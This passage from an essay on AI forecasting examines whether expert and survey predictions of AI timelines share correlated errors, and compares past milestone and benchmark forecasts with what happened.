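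Goldman and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Under Goldman's second route, an expert who checks someone else's reasons already adds evidence, and his critics can accept that an expert who only repeats someone else's view adds none. In practice, they disagree about how often experts only repeat others, and what a novice should assume when there is no way to find out.

Respondents to timeline surveys probably repeat what others have said more than the family doctor does. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so many of the others may have relied on dates they had heard. Respondents don't accept every famous forecast, but to pass Goldman's test they would have to reject wrong dates more often than right ones. They have had no chance to learn how to do that with dates decades away.

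Zach Barnett instead proposes judging dependence by whether the novice should have expected the experts to agree before hearing them. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's. In the odds example, someone who had heard the first survey would have given the second an 85% chance of agreeing, which is why its agreement changed the odds so little.

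Goldman's separate routes also don't guarantee independence, because common causes, like the sunshine in Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury example, can affect people who never meet. Surveying more people doesn't reduce the error that such causes produce.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal the correlation

If one survey gives 2047 and another 2050, the gap is three years whether both dates are nearly right or both are thirty years too late, because the true date cancels out when we subtract one result from the other. If each survey's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A small gap can therefore come from small errors or from large errors that the surveys share.

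| | Small, independent errors | Large, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of each survey | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Typical gap between the surveys | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Typical error of their average | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |

Readers can't tell from the gap alone which column is correct, although the average is three times as accurate in the first. The spread of answers within one survey is ambiguous for the same reason.

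To separate the two cases, researchers need many questions, on varied subjects, that both surveys asked and whose answers are now known. They can then calculate each survey's error on each question and check whether the errors are correlated. The arrival of human-level AI will eventually provide only one pair of errors for any two surveys, which is too few to calculate a correlation.

Until then, anyone who uses these formulas has to guess the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of getting people to judge correlations. Correlations that people stated directly varied less than those derived from other kinds of judgement. Training and experience with the subject both helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also improve them. For two surveys, a rough guess is often good enough, because the effective number is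 between 1.1 and 1.3 for any correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The guess matters more for large groups of people, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the maximum effective number from ten people to about three.

### How the 2016 milestone forecasts turned out

The machine-learning surveys covered narrower milestones as well as HLMI, and some of the forecast dates have passed. In February 2023, Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey. Respondents had estimated when a leading lab could do each task within a year if it chose to, so Levermore counted forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a lab to do the work.

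Levermore estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. The totals were close despite some large errors on individual tasks.

| | Even-chance date within 5.5 years | Even-chance date later |
|---|---|---|
| Judged feasible | 4 | 6 |
| Judged not yet feasible | 4 | 18 |

The respondents' forecasts were too early for four tasks, all involving games or robots: beating the best players at StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Their forecasts were too late for six tasks: writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, explaining a program's moves in a game, answering two kinds of difficult question, and creating video of a scene from a new angle. All but the last of these involved language or code, and the 1973 Delphi panel's errors had also clustered around language. The total came out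 right because the early and late errors nearly cancelled.

Levermore also calculated the respondents' Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Levermore took this as modest support for trusting their other forecasts.

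The support is weaker than those comparisons suggest. A forecast of 29% for all 32 tasks, roughly the respondents' average, would have scored about 0.22, so the respondents' knowledge of particular tasks hardly improved their score. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but a shuffle is easy to beat because it assigns some confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. However, Levermore's method rounded most of the respondents' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse than they deserved.

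The number of milestones counted as achieved also depends on who is judging. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones from the 2016 survey as achieved by January 2022, against an expected 3.9. For their own 2019 survey, they counted one, against an expected 1.7. Neither difference was statistically significant. One of the two milestones from the 2016 survey was beating professional testers at Atari games, which they credited to DeepMind's Agent57 program in March 2020. Nearly three years later, Levermore counted the same milestone as not yet met.

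### Did the surveys make the same mistakes?

Two milestones can be compared directly across the 2016 and 2019 surveys. If Zhang and colleagues are right about Atari, both surveys' dates for it were too late, since the 2016 respondents gave an even chance by late 2033 and the 2019 respondents by 2024. Both surveys' dates for Angry Birds, mid-2020 in the first and late 2022 in the second, were too early, since Levermore found that AI still couldn't beat the best players in early 2023. The surveys therefore erred in the same direction each time, although most of their respondents were different people. Shared error would produce this pattern, but two milestones are far too few to estimate ρ.

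Early checks like these are also biased, because no one can calculate a forecast's error in years until the milestone happens. By July 2019 AI had beaten top poker players, which the 2016 respondents had expected in mid-2021. A milestone that arrives ten years late won't appear in such a check until much later. A list of achieved milestones will therefore make forecasters look too cautious at first, even if their errors are balanced overall.

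The mathematics forecasts were too late for this bias to explain the error. In the half of the 2016 survey that asked for years, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition by 2051. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The 2019 respondents were much closer, since they expected this milestone 29 years sooner than the 2016 sample did.

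Later surveys in the series didn't simply correct the earlier errors. The forecast dates were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. The organisers asked about every old task again, including any they thought AI could already do, so some respondents may have given a future date for something a lab had already done.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

The best comparison of different kinds of forecaster comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). A fourth was about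 when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. If the questions had been unrelated, the four results together would have had a 1-in-500 chance, even by the experts' probabilities. But one mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve, could explain all four. The results are therefore better evidence that the groups shared an error than that either group is bad at forecasting in general.

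The groups also erred in the same direction on climate technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The institute chose these examples because they were surprising, so they probably overstate how often the groups erred together. The participants also spent part of the tournament trying to persuade one another, which may have made their errors more alike.

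In the tournament, the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Many of their errors must therefore have been independent enough to cancel. But even the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

A group with very different expectations made more varied errors. Half of the 421 volunteers in AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

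| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
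| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, three were clearly too low and two were too high, so forecasters didn't always underestimate AI. These volunteers were predicting only one year ahead, while the tournament participants were predicting up to three, so comparing their records doesn't show which group was more skilful.

The volunteers overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, and so did *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. The project also worked on the analysis of the volunteer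 survey, and both forecasts drew on people who expected powerful AI soon. The two groups may therefore have made the same error on SWE-Bench because they shared beliefs.

The most recent comparison covers the eighteen months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. So had Todd, who wrote in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Most of the forecasters who had been too optimistic were leaders of AI companies, and they had overestimated progress only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to take what these leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it within six to eighteen months.

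That rule treats the leaders' optimism as a known bias, which a reader can correct. The correction works only if the bias stays the same, and it may not apply to every kind of task. Experts and superforecasters have recently predicted dates that were too late for advances in language and mathematics, but the 2016 respondents predicted too early a date for folding laundry. HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it includes physical work, so the errors about language and mathematics alone don't justify moving every survey's date for human-level AI earlier.
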